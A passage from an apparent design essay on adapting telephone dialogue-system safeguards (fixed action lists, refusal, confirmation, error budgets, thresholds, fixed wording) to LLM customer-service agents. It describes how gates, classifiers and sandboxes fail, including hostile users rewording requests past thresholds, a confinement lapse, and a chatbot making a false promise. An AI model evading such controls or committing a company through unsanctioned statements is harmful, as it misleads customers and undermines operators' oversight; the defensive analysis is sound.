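*The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) suggests that choosing the next step is a large part of the difficulty. The researchers compared LLM agents with human experts at the same points in conversations. On long product-support calls, GPT-4o's choice of tools matched the experts' with a score of only 0.139, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers told the model which tools the expert had used, an LLM judge's ratings of its replies rose by 26.3%. This result is consistent with letting something other than the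 model choose the action, but here the choice came from an expert who had handled the actual call. The researchers did not test whether a hand-written program could choose as well, and they evaluated single replies rather than whole conversations.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, recommends tightly restricting an agent's scope when it deals with unknown parties. It advises companies to limit the agent's tools, give it narrow goals and have it follow set procedures, and lists refund disputes among the suitable jobs. Its alternative is a general-purpose agent that relies on shared identity and reputation systems, which it calls largely immature. The framework contains no measurements of either option, so its recommendation is expert judgement rather than evidence that restricting scope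 works.

### The fixed list of actions

The fixed action list carries over unchanged to an agent with narrow tools. A refund command with two fields is as easy to review as an entry on AT&T's list. Developers can also shorten the list as the conversation proceeds. One agent in *Beyond IVR* (2026) receives a new prompt and set of tools at each step of a procedure, much as Williams's controller permitted different actions at different points in a call.

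The list doesn't work for general tools such as a command line or a web browser, because a program often can't predict what a command will change. Sankar and colleagues' gate blocks general commands for this reason. In simulated attacks, 13% of the calls it blocked were to tools whose effects it could not model.

An agent that writes software can hardly work without a command line. Its developers can confine it to a copy of the system that contains nothing valuable, or use a classifier to check for dangerous commands. Both are worth doing, but neither provides a list of actions that somebody can review in advance. Confinement can also fail, as it did when a configuration error left Anthropic's test models connected to the internet.

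In long tasks, a series of permitted actions can also do serious harm. If a shop's agent may refund $100 per order, it could give away $100,000 by refunding 1,000 orders overnight. AT&T's system placed one call for one caller, so its designers had little need for a running total. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast an agent acts and how much it uses in total, though they note the right limits are difficult to choose.

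### The reject option

Older systems rejected a request when its confidence score was too low. This constraint needs changing for LLM agents, which must be able to refuse at two points. The model can decline a request before proposing an action, and the program can block an action the model has proposed.

The program's refusal is the more dependable of the two, but it covers only actions. A company still depends on the model or a separate detector to stop an agent from explaining photosynthesis or recommending a loan, and the OffTopicEval results show that models differ greatly in how well they refuse.

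A refusal should also include a reason. Task success averaged 68.9% when Sankar and colleagues' gate reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% when it named the rule and gave a hint. The number of blocked actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48.

Detailed reasons may help a hostile customer find the limits. A shop can reduce that risk by withholding the details of its fraud checks, but an ordinary refund limit should work even if every customer knows it.

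### Confirmation by consequence

The principle of asking users for confirmation based on how much harm an error would do also applies to LLM agents. For serious actions, it doesn't require a confidence score, which suits agents because they seldom have a useful one.

The way of asking for confirmation needs to change so that code, rather than the model, asks the question and the answer comes through a channel that only the customer controls. In Rasa's design, the program always asks before a transfer, but the LLM interprets the reply, so it could still mistake an unclear answer for a yes. Sankar and colleagues' gate requires confirmation on a trusted screen, and each confirmation is valid only once and only for the exact action shown. On a phone call, a key press would serve a similar purpose.

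Confirmation questions must also be rare, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Confirmation protects the customer from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the company from a dishonest customer, who will confirm a refund they aren't entitled to. Designers of telephone systems could often assume the caller was trying to get a task done. A company whose agent can pay out money also needs limits that the customer cannot override.

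### An error budget before handoff

The three-failure rule can carry over to LLM agents, but these agents produce few non-understandings, so the program would need to count other events, such as blocked actions, tool errors, repeated commands and customer corrections.

The count should also cover the whole task. Nearly all How May I Help You calls ended within five exchanges. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it completes five steps without an error about 95% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A counter that resets after every success might never reach three during a 100-step task, even if the agent made several errors. A developer could keep the limit on consecutive failures and add a limit for the whole task, as Anthropic does with blocked actions in Claude Code.

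Even a well-designed count will miss failures that the program cannot distinguish from normal conversation. In Laskar and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 failed the rule checks in 9.4% of conversations, while the judges failed it in 55% on average. An agent that handed over only after failing such checks would keep most of the conversations that the judges considered failures. The agent should therefore hand over whenever a user asks for a person, whatever the count, and company staff should read a sample of the conversations that seemed to go well.

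Horvitz and Paek's rule, which compares continuing with the machine to waiting in the queue for a person, could replace a fixed budget, but it requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. A company would have to estimate this from its own past conversations, and someone would have to check whether each customer's problem was solved.

### Confidence thresholds

Confidence thresholds mostly don't carry over as a way to decide whether to act, because an LLM agent that only writes a tool call provides no confidence score to compare with the threshold. Developers can ask the model how confident it is, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models often overestimate their own accuracy.

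The models behind Williams's probabilities used transcripts of 320 real calls, which showed how callers behaved and how the recogniser misheard them, rather than asking the system how sure it was. A company could do something similar by having people label a sample of its agent's proposed commands as right or wrong, then training a separate program to predict errors. It would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model or the prompt, or when customers' requests changed.

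A score threshold carefully tested on ordinary customers may work well for them but fail when a hostile user keeps rewording a message until it passes. This was far less of a concern in telephone systems, because a caller who fooled the classifier could only reach another item on the same short list.

Thresholds are still useful where a mistake does little harm. A separate detector can send doubtful requests to a person or trigger a clarifying question, as topic guardrails and fraud monitors already do. A high score should not replace a limit or an approval for an irreversible action.

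### Promises without a tool call

An agent can commit a company to something without using any tool. If the shop's agent tells the customer that the $400 refund is approved, the gate receives no command to block. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for a false statement its chatbot made on its website, although the chatbot had changed nothing in the airline's records. Yu and colleagues state that their gate does not cover rules about what an agent may say.

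A spoken dialogue system built under the older constraint said only sentences that somebody had approved. An LLM agent can follow the same constraint on certain subjects if the company gives up free conversation about them. For a refund, the program can wait until the payment succeeds, then send a fixed sentence with the amount from the payment record. When a customer asks about refund policy, the program can show the relevant paragraph of the policy instead of having the model explain it.

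Rasa's system uses prewritten replies but can have an LLM reword them to fit the conversation. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the rewording may not preserve the exact meaning, and they leave developers to decide whether that is acceptable. It usually is for a greeting, but the small gain in fluency is hardly worth the risk of misstating a refund deadline.

Fixed wording is difficult to enforce when the model writes the rest of the conversation freely. The model may tell a worried customer that "it should be fine" before the program shows the official answer. A checker can compare "I've issued your refund" with the log, but a vague reassurance is much harder to classify, and a customer may rely on either. A company that cannot accept this risk would have to restrict the agent to approved sentences whenever money or legal rights come up, which would make it sound much more like the telephone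 systems it replaced.
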